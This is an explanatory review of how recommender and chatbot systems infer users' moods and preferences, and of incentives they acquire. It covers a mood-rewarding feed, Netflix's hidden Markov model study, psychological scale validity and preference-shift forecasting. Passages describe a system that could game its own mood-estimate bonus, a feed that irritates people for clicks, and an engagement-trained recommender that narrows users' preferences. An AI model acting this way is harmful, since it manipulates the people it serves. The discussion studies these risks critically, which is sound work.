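The independence assumption rules out hidden common causes. Suppose an exam week makes a student scroll more and feel more stressed, but the scrolling and the stress don't affect each other. Then neither direction leaves an independent error, but the algorithm must still order the two variables, and because they are correlated it will usually draw an arrow between them. A feed that acted on this arrow would reduce the student's scrolling without reducing the stress. Exams, illness and quarrels rarely appear in a platform's records, so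 the assumption is implausible for mood. Jain and colleagues concede that it may not hold for real users. They describe their graphs as specific to each user, but with 30 daily records per user and 19 variables, an individual graph would rest on very little data.

The algorithm's results feed into the reward. When a user has spent three or more days in a negative or neutral state, the system switches from maximising engagement to a learned policy with the reward

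$$R = R_{\text{eng}} + \alpha R_{\text{emo}} + \beta R_{\text{cause}}.$$

The first term is engagement. The second is a fixed bonus when the user's state changes from negative to neutral or positive. The third rewards improvement in the variables that DirectLiNGAM identified as causes of mood.

On a real platform, the system would have to award the bonus using its own estimate of mood. The diagram would then have a path from videos through viewing behaviour and estimated mood to the reward, without passing through actual mood. The diagram admits an incentive on the estimate, so the system could earn the bonus by getting a stressed user to scroll less and watch more. Because steady viewing with frequent interaction counts as happiness, the mood bonus would partly be a second reward for engagement. The bonus also rewards recoveries without penalising relapses, so the system earns less of it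 from a user who stays happy all month than from one who repeatedly relapses and recovers.

Jain and colleagues report that in simulation, the system cut the average number of negative days from 5.22 to 2.14, with 2.25% less engagement. Swings between strong positive and negative states became rare, so the policy apparently did not learn to cause relapses. But a table in the paper lists 14.98 negative days for the full system, which does not fit with 2.14. The paper also states that removing the mood bonus made every emotional outcome worse, although the table shows slightly faster recovery without it. These inconsistencies make the results weak evidence that the method works even in simulation.

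### Reading emotion from faces, voices and text

Facial movements might be more direct evidence of emotion than scrolling, but *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, argues that they are not a reliable guide to feeling. People often don't scowl when angry, and they also scowl when concentrating or confused, so software that correctly detects a scowl may still be wrong to infer anger. Expressions also vary with culture and situation.

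Voices and text raise the same difficulty. Fang and colleagues ran a speech-emotion program and a text-sentiment program on ChatGPT's output, and the programs rated the engaging voice as happier than the neutral one. This was a reasonable check on how the voice sounded, which is what such programs measure. Inferring from a happy voice that a human speaker is happy requires a further assumption.

Researchers who combine several signals reply that signals too weak to rely on alone may still be useful together. A scowl could mean many things, but fewer if it comes with a raised voice and an angry message. How much combining signals helps depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose a face reader, a voice reader and a text reader each identify a person's mood correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority of the three is right 78% of the time. If all three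 are wrong on the same occasions, for instance when someone hides sadness from a colleague, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

People who hide a feeling tend to control their face, voice and words together, so all three signals may closely match the emotion they display but not the one they feel. Checking whether the signals match each other can't reveal this, and neither can comparing the system's estimates with observers' labels, because observers see and hear the same display. A better test would prompt people at random moments to report how they feel and compare the system's estimates with their answers, including after the system has changed what they see. Self-reports also contain errors, but at least some of these have different causes from the errors in the system's estimates.

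The European Union's AI Act restricts emotion recognition partly because of these doubts. Its preamble notes that emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires deployers to tell people when they are exposed to it.

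The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The European Commission's guidelines on the prohibition exclude inference from the content of written text, but include inference from the way a person types. A companion chatbot that infers loneliness from a user's messages is therefore outside the ban, even if an employer provides it. A feed that infers stress from the rhythm of someone's scrolling is harder to classify, but the ban could apply only if people use it at work or in education.

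## Viewer mood inferred from behaviour at Netflix

Netflix researchers have also tried to infer mood from behaviour to learn which viewers respond to a new recommender. In *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes*, Lan, Kallus and Chou (2026) start from the idea that a subscriber may look for something new one week and rewatch old favourites the next, and that recommendations matter more to someone looking for something new. They prove that a recommender's effect on users in each hidden state is identifiable under stated assumptions, and apply their method to an experiment with about 24 million users.

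### A hidden Markov model

The states come from a hidden Markov model, in which a person is in one of a fixed number of states each day and nobody observes which. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (Zubia and Jansen, 2026) defines the model by the probabilities of starting in each state, of moving between states from one day to the next, and of what an observer sees in each state. Today's state depends only on yesterday's, and today's behaviour depends only on today's state.

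Suppose there are two states, exploring and rewatching, and half of users start in each. A user stays in the same state from one day to the next with probability 0.8. Exploring users start a new title on 70% of days and rewatching users on 20%. If a user starts a new title two days in a row, four sequences of states could have produced that record. Their probabilities are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{exploring, exploring:}\quad & 0.5\times0.7\times0.8\times0.7=0.196\\
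\text{exploring, rewatching:}\quad & 0.5\times0.7\times0.2\times0.2=0.014\\
\text{rewatching, exploring:}\quad & 0.5\times0.2\times0.2\times0.7=0.014\\
\text{rewatching, rewatching:}\quad & 0.5\times0.2\times0.8\times0.2=0.016
\end{aligned}$$

They add up to 0.24. The sequences that end in exploring account for 0.21 of this, so the user is exploring on the second day with probability 0.875. After a single new title, the probability would have been 0.78.

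This calculation assumes the model's probabilities are known. Netflix has to learn them from viewing records, which it can do only if no other set of probabilities would produce the same records.

### When viewing records determine the states

Strictly speaking, there is always another set, because swapping the states' labels doesn't change the predicted viewing, just as it didn't change the predicted answers in the earlier mood survey. A model with five states has 120 equivalent labellings. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the data determine everything except the labels.

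Even that much requires several signals of the same state. With two states and two yes-or-no signals, even unlimited data give only three independent numbers, because the probabilities of the four combinations of answers add up to one. The model has five unknowns: the share of people in one state, and the chance of a yes to each signal in each state. With a third signal, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. This is why three survey questions were enough to recover two hidden groups in the earlier example.

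Counting is only a rough guide, and Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, cite a model with three states and four yes-or-no signals that has enough numbers on paper but still isn't identifiable. They rely instead on a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. It applies to three signals that are independent of each other once the state is known. With $r$ states, the model is identifiable up to relabelling if

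$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2r+2.$$

Each $I$ measures how well one signal separates the states. In a table where each row lists the signal's probabilities in one state, $I$ is the largest number $k$ such that every set of $k$ rows is linearly independent. With two states, $I$ is 2 if the signal's probabilities differ between them and 1 if they don't. The sum of the three $I$ values must be at least 6, so all three signals must distinguish the states.

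In a hidden Markov model, one kind of observation can supply all three signals, because yesterday's, today's and tomorrow's behaviour are independent of each other once today's state is known. Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013) prove in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* that three consecutive observations are enough to identify the model if the number of states is known, no state's pattern of behaviour is a weighted combination of the others', and the matrix of transition probabilities has full rank. With two states, full rank means that today's state affects the chances of tomorrow's. If it didn't, each day in the example would be an independent draw with a 45% chance of a new title, and the records would be consistent with any mix of states that averages 45%.

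Allman and colleagues also show how many days are needed in almost all cases when behaviour falls into a few categories. For five states, their formula gives nine consecutive days if the record shows only whether a user watched anything, and three if it distinguishes six kinds of day. Netflix used 180 days of records, so the record is probably long enough.

Similar states are a bigger worry. Pham, Le and colleagues (2026) show in *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* that a model can fit the observations closely and still be badly wrong about states that look alike. In the models they study, each state produces observations that follow a bell curve around its own centre. Halving the distance between two centres can increase the worst-case error in locating them about fourfold, and halving the distances among four centres can increase it 64-fold.

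All these results also assume that the model has the right form. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a recommender's hidden state can take any form and affect preferences in any way, no number of logged interactions can determine it. A hidden Markov model avoids this by assuming that there are only a few states and that, given those states, behaviour on different days is independent. But someone who finishes a series on Monday may start a new one on Tuesday whatever their mood. If the model leaves this out, one of its states may represent a gap between series instead of a mood.

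### From group effects to state effects

Lan and colleagues take a correctly specified hidden Markov model as given and prove that the effects in each state are then identifiable. Their main additional assumption, which they call treatment-effect sufficiency, is that among users in the same state, past behaviour tells nothing more about the effect of the treatment. If $q_s(H)$ is the probability that a user with viewing history $H$ is in state $s$, and $\tau_s$ is the average effect in that state, then the average effect among users with that history is

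$$\delta(H)=\sum_s q_s(H)\,\tau_s.$$

Randomisation identifies the left side and the hidden Markov model supplies the probabilities, so only the state effects are unknown.

Suppose that users in group A are exploring with probability 0.9 and rewatching with probability 0.1, and that the probabilities in group B are 0.3 and 0.7. A new recommender raises a viewing score by 4.6 points in group A and 2.2 in group B. Then

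$$0.9\,\tau_1+0.1\,\tau_2=4.6,\qquad 0.3\,\tau_1+0.7\,\tau_2=2.2,$$

and the only solution is an effect of 5 points on exploring users and 1 point on rewatching users. Nobody needs to know which state any individual was in.

If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 in both groups, both would show an effect of 3.4 points, and the two equations would be the same. Effects of 5 and 1 would solve them, as would 1 and 7, or 3.4 in both states. When the groups' probabilities are close but not equal, small errors can greatly change the estimated gap between the states. An error of 0.1 points in group A's effect changes that gap by 0.17 points in the original example, but by 1 point if the groups' exploring probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5.

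Simpler methods give biased answers even when the state probabilities are exactly right. Assigning each user to their most likely state would give 4.6 and 2.2 here. Counting each user partly towards each state, in proportion to the probabilities, would give 4.0 and 2.5 if the groups were of equal size. Both methods blend the states, which makes them look more alike than they are.

Lan and colleagues tested this in a simulation with three states, true effects of −1, 0 and 1, and a signal that indicated the right state 80% of the time. With 50,000 users, their method had a typical error of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for assigning each user to one state and 0.42 for counting each user partly in each state. This advantage depends on having enough data. With 500 users and a signal that was right only 40% of the time, the method's typical error was 1.39, nearly twice that of assigning each user to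 one state.

The sufficiency assumption is harder to defend than the algebra. Suppose mood makes no difference to the effect. Group A consists of new subscribers, who gain 4.6 points in either mood, and group B consists of long-standing subscribers, who gain 2.2. The equations would still give effects of 5 and 1 for the two moods, and an analyst would attribute to mood a difference caused by length of subscription. More groups provide a partial check. If the assumption holds, a third group with mood probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 should show an effect of 3.4, so an effect of 2 would count against it. But as Lan and colleagues note, violations in different states can cancel out, in which case the groups' effects would not reveal them.

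The paper also derives a limit on the error in the state effects when responses vary within a state by no more than an amount the analyst specifies, but it doesn't report this limit for the Netflix data. It shows that such errors only move effects between states, so the average over all users stays correct.

The method can also give wrong effects if the analyst assumes the wrong number of states. In one of the paper's examples, there are three states with effects of 0, 0 and 1, but the analyst fits only two. The method then returns effects of about −0.17 and 0.83, so the recommender appears to harm some users when it harms none.

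### The Netflix experiment

The experiment randomly assigned users to the existing recommender or to one of three versions of a new one. Lan and colleagues fitted the hidden Markov model to 10% of the users and estimated effects on the other 90%. The model uses daily data on whether a user watched anything, for how long, and what kind of viewing it was: starting a title, continuing one, finishing one, starting and finishing on the same day, or rewatching. The model adjusts for the day of the week and each user's recent habits, so that a state represents behaviour that is unusual for that person.

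The researchers compared how well models with two to seven states predicted viewing on later days. Adding a fifth state improved the score by 0.0072 per day, but adding a sixth improved it by only 0.0018 and a seventh by another 0.0020, so they stopped at five. Five is a sensible choice for summarising viewing, but the scores give little reason to think that users really have five states, as the proof requires.

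The researchers call the states mostly inactive, low-activity, rewatch-heavy, continuation-heavy and broad-engagement. State probabilities varied enough between users for the equations to have a stable solution. The condition number, one measure of this, was 6.5. It would be about 3 for groups A and B if they were equally large, and infinite if all users had the same probabilities.

The outcome measured how many days users were active. In the continuation-heavy and broad-engagement states, all three versions of the new recommender had significantly positive effects. In the other three states, the effects were "not statistically significant in all treatment arms", which could mean that none was significant or that only some were. The paper plots the effects with 95% confidence intervals but doesn't give the effect sizes in the text.

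The positive results are unlikely to be due to chance, since they recur in the same two states across three versions, although all the comparisons share one control group. The evidence that the effect differs between states is weaker. An effect can be statistically significant in one state and not in another even if it is similar in both, so the difference itself needs to be tested.

Lan and colleagues also correct for errors in the fitted hidden Markov model. In simulations, the correction reduced the average squared error by 31% when the model was fitted to data from 600 or 1,200 users. But the simulated users followed a hidden Markov model with five states, so the simulations didn't test for errors from choosing the wrong kind of model.

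### Mood before and after the recommendation

In a causal influence diagram of this experiment, mood is an effect modifier, because the researchers infer it from what people watched before the experiment began. The diagram therefore admits no instrumental control incentive on mood, even though Netflix could use inferred mood to decide who gets the new recommender.

An incentive to change mood would concern mood after the recommendation, which is a mediator, as in the diagram of a feed that gains clicks by irritating people. The state effects do not isolate the path through this later mood. If exploring users gain 5 points, the recommendations might suit people who are already exploring, keep people exploring for longer, or both. The hidden Markov model cannot separate these two effects, because its probabilities of moving between states are the same whatever Netflix recommends. Models built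 to study changing preferences do let recommendations affect the hidden state.

The study could be extended by inferring states after the experiment began and comparing the groups. Randomisation would identify the recommender's effect on later mood only if each mood still produced the same viewing as before. If users start more new titles, more of them may be exploring, or new titles may be easier to find and nobody's mood may have changed. A model with fixed viewing habits for each state would show a change of mood in both cases. The Facebook experiment raised the same problem with users' posts.

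Adjusting for recent habits creates the opposite risk. If a recommender got someone to watch more over several months, the person's baseline would rise too, and the model could classify their heavier viewing as normal. It would then miss the slow changes that matter most for studying a recommender's incentive to form habits in its viewers.

### Whether the states are moods

The states need not be moods, since the same equations would work for any hidden grouping that satisfied the assumptions. The researchers' names for the five states describe viewing rather than feelings. They describe the states as temporary behavioural contexts, which is more accurate than "mood". One of their examples of a mood is having recently finished a series, which is a fact about what someone has watched.

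Many things besides mood could put a user in a given state. A mostly inactive user may be travelling or studying for exams, and one who rewatches a lot may have a toddler who wants the same film every evening. The results can also be explained without mood. People who rarely open Netflix see few of its recommendations, so a new recommender has little chance to affect them, however receptive they might be.

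Netflix could test whether the states track mood by asking a random sample of users, as they open the app, how they feel and whether they want something new or familiar. If they do, the answers should differ between states, even among users who have watched equally often. If users who rewatch a lot were no more likely than others to want something familiar, "nostalgic" would be the wrong name for their state, even if the model predicted their viewing perfectly. The paper doesn't report comparing the states with what users say about their moods.

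## Whether a psychological scale measures a single cause

If Netflix surveyed its users and their answers matched the states inferred from their viewing, those states would track something people report, but it might not act as a single cause. "Wanting something familiar" could cover tiredness, homesickness and watching with a small child, each with its own effect on what a person watches next. A diagram that puts one node on the path to the reward treats them as a single cause with one effect. Psychologists have long argued over the same assumption in questionnaires.

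### Two readings of a score

A loneliness score might average answers about how often people lack company, feel left out, and have nobody to confide in. A single hidden trait may cause all three answers, with any effects of loneliness depending only on that trait. Alternatively, the score may combine three conditions that tend to occur together but have different effects. For example, perhaps only people with nobody to confide in keep returning to a companion chatbot. A diagram with one "loneliness" node assumes the single-trait interpretation.

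Psychologists usually check a questionnaire with factor analysis, which estimates how many hidden variables it takes to explain the correlations among the answers. If one is enough, they tend to treat the score as a measure of one thing. But the correlations don't show what effects each condition has. They could be exactly the same whether all three conditions bring people back to the chatbot or only one does.

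Correlated answers on a psychological scale don't establish that a single cause produced them. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, gives the example of intelligence tests. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, which psychologists traditionally explained by a single general factor. Van der Maas and colleagues propose instead that separate abilities strengthen one another as a person develops. Eronen judges that this explains the results at least as well, though the debate continues.

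### A test that can reject the single cause

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, show that data can contradict the single-trait reading even though nobody observes the trait. They start from the standard model, in which the answer to item $i$ is

$$X_i=\lambda_i\,\eta+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\eta$ is the hidden trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item reflects it, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. They call the model structural if the answers themselves affect nothing else, and if other things can affect the answers only through $\eta$. In that case, any difference between two groups, $Z=1$ and $Z=0$, must appear in every item in proportion to its $\lambda$:

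$$\frac{E(X_i\mid Z=1)-E(X_i\mid Z=0)}{\lambda_i}=\frac{E(X_j\mid Z=1)-E(X_j\mid Z=0)}{\lambda_j}.$$

Suppose the three loneliness items are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and their pairwise correlations are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. If their errors are independent, each correlation is the product of two $\lambda$s, so the $\lambda$s must be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. A chatbot that reduces the trait by half a standard deviation should then reduce the three answers by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. If the reductions in a trial were 0.40, 0.30 and zero, the chatbot could not have acted on the answers through a single trait.

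Researchers can also use groups from outside an experiment, such as people who later died and people who survived, and they don't have to adjust for confounders. If poverty, for example, both makes people dissatisfied and shortens their lives, it affects the answers only through the trait, so the proportions still hold.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has five items and does well on the usual statistical checks. Kim and colleagues had used the scale in a large American study of health and retirement. After adjusting for health, income, personality and many other factors, they found that people in the most satisfied third were 26% less likely to die within four years than people in the least satisfied third. For four of the items, taken one at a time, the risk of death among satisfied people was between 0.72 and 0.85 times the risk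 among dissatisfied people. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the risk was 0.98 times as high, which is practically the same.

With answers from 12,135 people, the test statistic was 57.25. If the single-trait reading were true, the statistic would average about 4, and a value this large would occur about once in a hundred billion samples. This version of the test assumes independent errors, so VanderWeele and Vansteelandt also ran one that doesn't need estimates of the $\lambda$s but needs at least three groups. They compared four groups, defined by survival and earlier physical activity, and again decisively rejected the single-trait reading.

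Both versions still assume that answers rise in a straight line with the trait. If most fairly satisfied people already gave one item the top score, the proportions could fail for that item even with a single cause. The test also doesn't show whether the items have effects of their own or there are several hidden traits. Dropping the item about regret might restore the proportions for mortality, but they could still fail for another outcome. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still consider the scale a useful outcome that summarises several aspects of satisfaction people may care about.

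### Several versions of the same score

In *Constructed measures and causal inference*, VanderWeele (2020) argues that it is rarely realistic to assume a single hidden cause for psychological and social measures. Psychologists call a model reflective if a hidden variable causes the answers to a scale's questions, and formative if the answers jointly make up the variable. VanderWeele argues that both models are usually wrong because they reduce the causes to one number. He proposes that a reality with many dimensions produces the answers, and that researchers then construct a score from those answers.

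His main example is social integration. A study of 76,362 American nurses added up points for attending religious services, taking part in community groups, having close friends and being married. The most integrated quarter developed heart disease at 0.79 times the rate of the least integrated quarter. When the components were analysed separately, the ratio was 0.82 for attending services more than once a week and close to 1 for the others. These associations may be confounded, but they give little reason to think that "social integration" has a single effect on the heart.

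VanderWeele shows that such a score can still have a causal interpretation. If $k$ stands for the particular condition behind a person's score, and nothing confounds its effect on the outcome $Y$, the difference in outcomes between people with scores $a$ and $a^*$ is

$$\sum_k E[Y_k]\,P(k\mid a)-\sum_k E[Y_k]\,P(k\mid a^*).$$

This is the result of an imaginary trial with two groups. Each person in the first group is given a condition drawn at random from those found among people who score $a$, and each person in the second is given one drawn at random from those found among people who score $a^*$. Nobody could run the trial without knowing what the conditions are.

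In the earlier companion chatbot example, lonely users returned on 70% of days and other users on 40%. Suppose that half the lonely users lack friends and return on 60% of days, while the other half lack a partner and return on 80%. The formula gives loneliness an effect of 30 percentage points. But a reply that helps someone find friends lowers their return rate by 20 points, and one that helps someone find a partner lowers it by 40. If three-quarters of lonely users lacked a partner, the formula would give 35 points, although neither condition's effect had changed.

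### Interventions that change several states

Replacing the score with separate nodes for friends and partners, or for belief and mood, creates another problem, which is that it's hard to change one node alone. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are usually "fat-handed", meaning they change several variables at once. To find out whether negative thoughts cause anxiety, for example, a researcher would have to change the thoughts without affecting anxiety in any other way. But an exercise that reduces negative thoughts may also change a person's attention or motivation. Because researchers measure these states only indirectly, they can't easily tell what else the exercise changed.

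Eronen's argument doesn't apply to experiments that randomise something outside the mind. Randomly assigning people to a warm or cold chatbot identifies the chatbot's effect on sadness at goodbye, but not the effect of that sadness on later visits, because the chatbot may have changed other psychological states too.

The instrumental control incentive depends on just this kind of separation, because an analyst who tests for an incentive on belief has to change belief and leave mood as it is. Suppose that a warm reply, compared with a neutral one, raises a user's belief that the chatbot understands them by one unit and their mood by one unit, and that the chance of a return visit rises by 0.40. If $b$ and $m$ are the effects of a unit of belief and a unit of mood, and these effects simply add up, then

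$$b+m=0.40.$$

If every available reply raises belief and mood by equal amounts, the data can establish only this equation, even with perfect measures of both. If neither effect is negative, the incentive on belief could be anything from zero to 0.40. Changing belief while holding mood fixed would determine the exact value, but no available reply does that.

Researchers may not need such a precise intervention. Suppose a more factual reply raises belief by one unit and mood by half a unit, and return visits rise by 0.30. Then $b+0.5m=0.30$, and the two equations give 0.20 for each effect. This calculation works if the replies affect return visits only through belief and mood. The same algebra separated exploring from rewatching users at Netflix, and it fails in the same way if the replies change belief and mood in nearly the same proportions.

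No set of replies will help separate belief from mood if the two aren't distinct states. Believing that nobody likes you may be part of being in a low mood. Some philosophers count a variable as a cause only if someone can specify how to intervene on it, while others, including Pearl, are more permissive. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* offers a general account of well-defined interventions but expresses doubt that any definition could settle the debate. The equations of a structural causal influence model will always return a number for the incentive on belief, but if belief and mood can't vary independently, that number may not describe anything that could happen to a user.

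### Realism and coarse nodes

The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends a realist view of latent variables. According to Eronen, Borsboom and colleagues hold that a test is valid only if differences in the attribute cause differences in the test results. The usual models support a causal reading because they assume that answers become independent of each other once the latent variable is fixed. That assumption makes sense if the latent variable is the common cause of the answers, but is hard to justify if it only summarises them. A realist can therefore still believe in latent causes and treat the result for the Satisfaction with Life Scale as a reason to look for better attributes.

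This is a good standard for validity, but stating it doesn't show that a particular scale meets it. Eronen's example is "impaired concentration", which patients use to describe a blank mind, intrusive thoughts and drifting off topic. If these have different causes and effects, no single attribute called impaired concentration causes the answers. Eronen accepts that a score may still be useful for prediction, as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. Such a score could be a proxy in a causal influence diagram, but an analyst shouldn't place it between the decision and the reward.

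Mental states may still affect behaviour, even though it is difficult to know which state an intervention changed. In *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, Eronen himself argues that beliefs and desires are real causes of behaviour. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, likewise defends explaining behaviour by how it would have differed if a psychological state had been different.

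An analyst can sometimes avoid the difficulty by using a coarser node. If belief and mood form one node, the analyst asks what would happen if both took the values they would have had after a neutral reply. In the example, the answer is 0.40 regardless of how the effect divides between belief and mood. A coarse node also works for loneliness if its components affect the objective in the same way. If people without friends and people without partners all returned on 70% of days, the proportion of each group would no longer matter.

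This approach has a danger, which Franklin-Hall (2016) identifies in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*. She argues that the interventionist theory of explanation places too few limits on the choice of variables, so it either can't favour high-level explanations or favours ones so general that they explain almost nothing. A node called "whatever makes the user return" illustrates the problem. By definition, its components all affect return visits in the same way, but the node doesn't show what the system would change in the user. To be informative, a coarse node needs a definition that doesn't mention the objective. It may also have to be split when the question changes, because two kinds of loneliness could have the same effect on visits but very different effects on health.

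### Two proposals from 2026

In *You Are in Control of Your State*, Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee (2026) use a very broad latent state. They describe a student who gets the same comment on two essays a week apart. She spends two hours rewriting the first essay but avoids the second for three days. They attribute the difference to her state, a changing set of weights on the biological, physiological and psychological factors that determine how she responds. They argue that people can control their outcomes by intervening on this state at the right time.

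They define the state as whatever, together with the event and the person's history, determines the chances of the next decision and outcome. If the student responds differently to the same comment, her state could have been different under this definition, so the story can't be evidence against the theory. They also note that improving sleep affects both confidence and clarity about goals, more in some people than in others. In Eronen's terms, this is a fat-handed intervention. It might help the student a lot without showing which part of her state mattered.

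Controllability is still a hypothesis. Biswas and colleagues draw on 24 months of observations from a platform with more than 200,000 users, but they report only general patterns. They present no data from validated instruments and don't claim that any specific intervention works. Their paper lists seven testable predictions, and they plan a separate empirical paper.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, are more specific. Their program simulates users of recommender systems, each with three states between 0 and 1 called cognitive reserve, emotional satisfaction and self-congruence. Cognitive reserve, $C$, changes after each item according to

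$$C_{t+1}=C_t+0.35\,(A_t-F_t),$$

where $A$ is the item's attractiveness and $F$ is a fatigue score based on how demanding the item is and how much it resembles earlier ones. The program keeps the result between 0 and 1. With a reserve of 0.6, attractiveness of 0.3 and fatigue of 0.7, the reserve falls to 0.46.

In this program, a researcher can set the satisfaction variable and hold cognitive reserve fixed. An incentive on satisfaction is therefore well defined for the simulated users, but it is well defined for real users only if they have a state that works like that variable.

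The tests of PsyBer-Agent don't address this question. Real browsing records contain clicks but no psychological states, so Zhang and colleagues feed the clicks through their own equations to produce reference states, then compare the simulated states with those. They acknowledge that this measures consistency within the model, not agreement with independently measured human states. They also report that the program reproduces real behaviour more closely than simulators that rely only on prompting a language model. This is useful evidence about clicks, but clicks that depend on the reserve can't show whether attractiveness or fatigue changed. Only the difference between the two affects the reserve, so making items 0.1 more attractive has the same effect on it as making them 0.1 less tiring.

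### What validation would involve

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the psychological attribute it is supposed to capture. To establish it for a node, researchers could start by comparing several measures of the same state. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) explains how this can expose a faulty measurement model. In the loneliness example, the second item's $\lambda$ is 0.75 times the first's. Researchers can estimate this ratio by dividing the chatbot's effect on the second item by its effect on the first (0.30 by 0.40), or by dividing the two items' correlations with the third item in the same order (also 0.30 by 0.40). If the two estimates differ markedly, at least one assumption is wrong. The measures should also be of different kinds, because answers to three questions in one sitting can share the same errors. For fatigue, researchers could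 compare what users report with how their performance declines on a demanding task.

A measure also needs measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of a trait tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. With AI systems, the groups to compare include users before and after they start using the system. Suppose 40% of people say they have nobody to confide in before they get a companion chatbot, and 25% say so a month later. Some of those whose answers changed may have made friends, while others may now count the chatbot as a confidant. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt warn that a treatment that acts directly on some items can change the correlations among them, so a scale that fitted one trait before a product's release may not fit it afterwards. They add that invariance doesn't guarantee that the items have similar effects on later outcomes.

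The most demanding check is to predict the effect of a new intervention. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) describes learning causal structure by intervening on one variable at a time. If changing $s$ alters $u$ and $t$, changing $u$ alters only $t$, and changing $t$ alters neither, the simplest explanation is a chain from $s$ through $u$ to $t$. But the same pattern would appear if $s$ also affected $t$ directly, and it could also come from a fat-handed intervention on $s$, meaning one that directly changes other variables too.

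A numerical prediction is harder to get right by accident. In the belief and mood example, the estimated effect from the two replies was 0.20 per unit for each state. A third reply that raises belief by half a unit and mood by a full unit should therefore raise return visits by 0.30. If visits rose by only 0.10, the effects might not add up, the reply might work through some other state, or one of the nodes might not be a single cause.

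Researchers could test PsyBer-Agent in a similar way. Its equations imply that a run of near-identical videos increases fatigue. Researchers could record the program's forecasts, randomly assign real users to a repetitive or a varied feed, then measure their clicks and how tired they say they are. If the program predicted the clicks correctly but got the tiredness wrong, it would still be a useful simulator of behaviour, though its fatigue variable would need a different name.

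## Estimating preference shifts before a recommender is deployed

Forecasting how a new recommender will change its users is most useful before its release, because afterwards the users have already changed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that designers should forecast these changes, judge whether they are acceptable, and if necessary train the recommender to avoid them. Their method needs an assumption about how preferences produce choices, and records of what users saw and chose, which platforms already keep.

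### From past choices to future preferences

In this method, each user has an unobserved internal state that includes their current preferences, represented by a list of numbers, $u$. Each item has a list of the same length, $x$, and the dot product $u\cdot x$ is the item's value to the user. At each step, the recommender shows a selection of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The slate then affects how the internal state changes. Like the model used at Netflix, this is a hidden Markov model, but here recommendations can change the hidden state.

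Carroll and colleagues assume they know the choice model, the rule that links a person's preferences to what the person chooses. In their tests, the chance of picking an item is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by $e^{\beta\,u\cdot x}$, where $\beta$ measures how consistently the user picks what they prefer. When $\beta$ is zero, preferences don't affect choices, and when it is high, the user nearly always picks their favourite item.

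The researchers then train a neural network on the histories of many users. At each point in a history, the network outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model converts this into a probability for each item in the next slate, and training adjusts the network so that the items users picked get high probability. The training data contain no direct information about anyone's preferences.

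To forecast a new recommender's effect, the network first estimates a user's preferences from their real history. The new recommender then supplies a slate, the choice model simulates the user's choice, and the method adds both to the history as if they had happened. Repeating these steps produces one possible future, and averaging many such futures produces the forecast. A second version of the method estimates a user's initial preferences and simulates how they would have developed under a different recommender. Designers need this version because the current recommender may already have changed its users.

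### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues list a few kinds of preference change that they trust not to be very harmful, which they call safe shifts, and flag any recommender whose forecast effects differ greatly from these. They do not try to define bad changes, and the forecast alone does not show whether a change is bad. One candidate for a safe shift is no change, which is crude because people often change their minds for good reasons. The other is the change that would occur under a recommender that picks items at random. This is a practical substitute for their ideal, the preferences of someone who could see and consider all the available content.

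To measure how far a recommender departs from a safe shift, they take the items users chose and compare how well those items suit the users' actual preferences and the safe ones:

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t\cdot u_t-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

This resembles the test for an instrumental control incentive, but $D$ also holds the chosen items fixed, even though users with different preferences would have chosen different items. A large $D$ therefore suggests an incentive to shift preferences but doesn't measure it exactly.

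Designers can also use $D$ as a penalty in training. Carroll and colleagues trained a penalised recommender to maximise the sum of three scores, which rate the chosen items by the user's current preferences, by the user's initial preferences, and by the preferences the user would have had under the random recommender.

### Results in simulation

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users chose most consistently at 270 degrees, where $\beta$ was 4, with a smaller peak in consistency at 80 degrees, where $\beta$ was 1. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by shifting users' preferences to 270 degrees. The simulated users also tended to adopt preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, an idea adapted from an economic theory.

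A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences into one small region. A myopic recommender, which considered only the current step, did the same to a lesser degree. Under the random recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other peak. The "natural" shift is therefore the change in preferences under a random feed, which is not the same as having no feed.

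| Chosen items rated by | Myopic | Long-term | Penalised long-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under the random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

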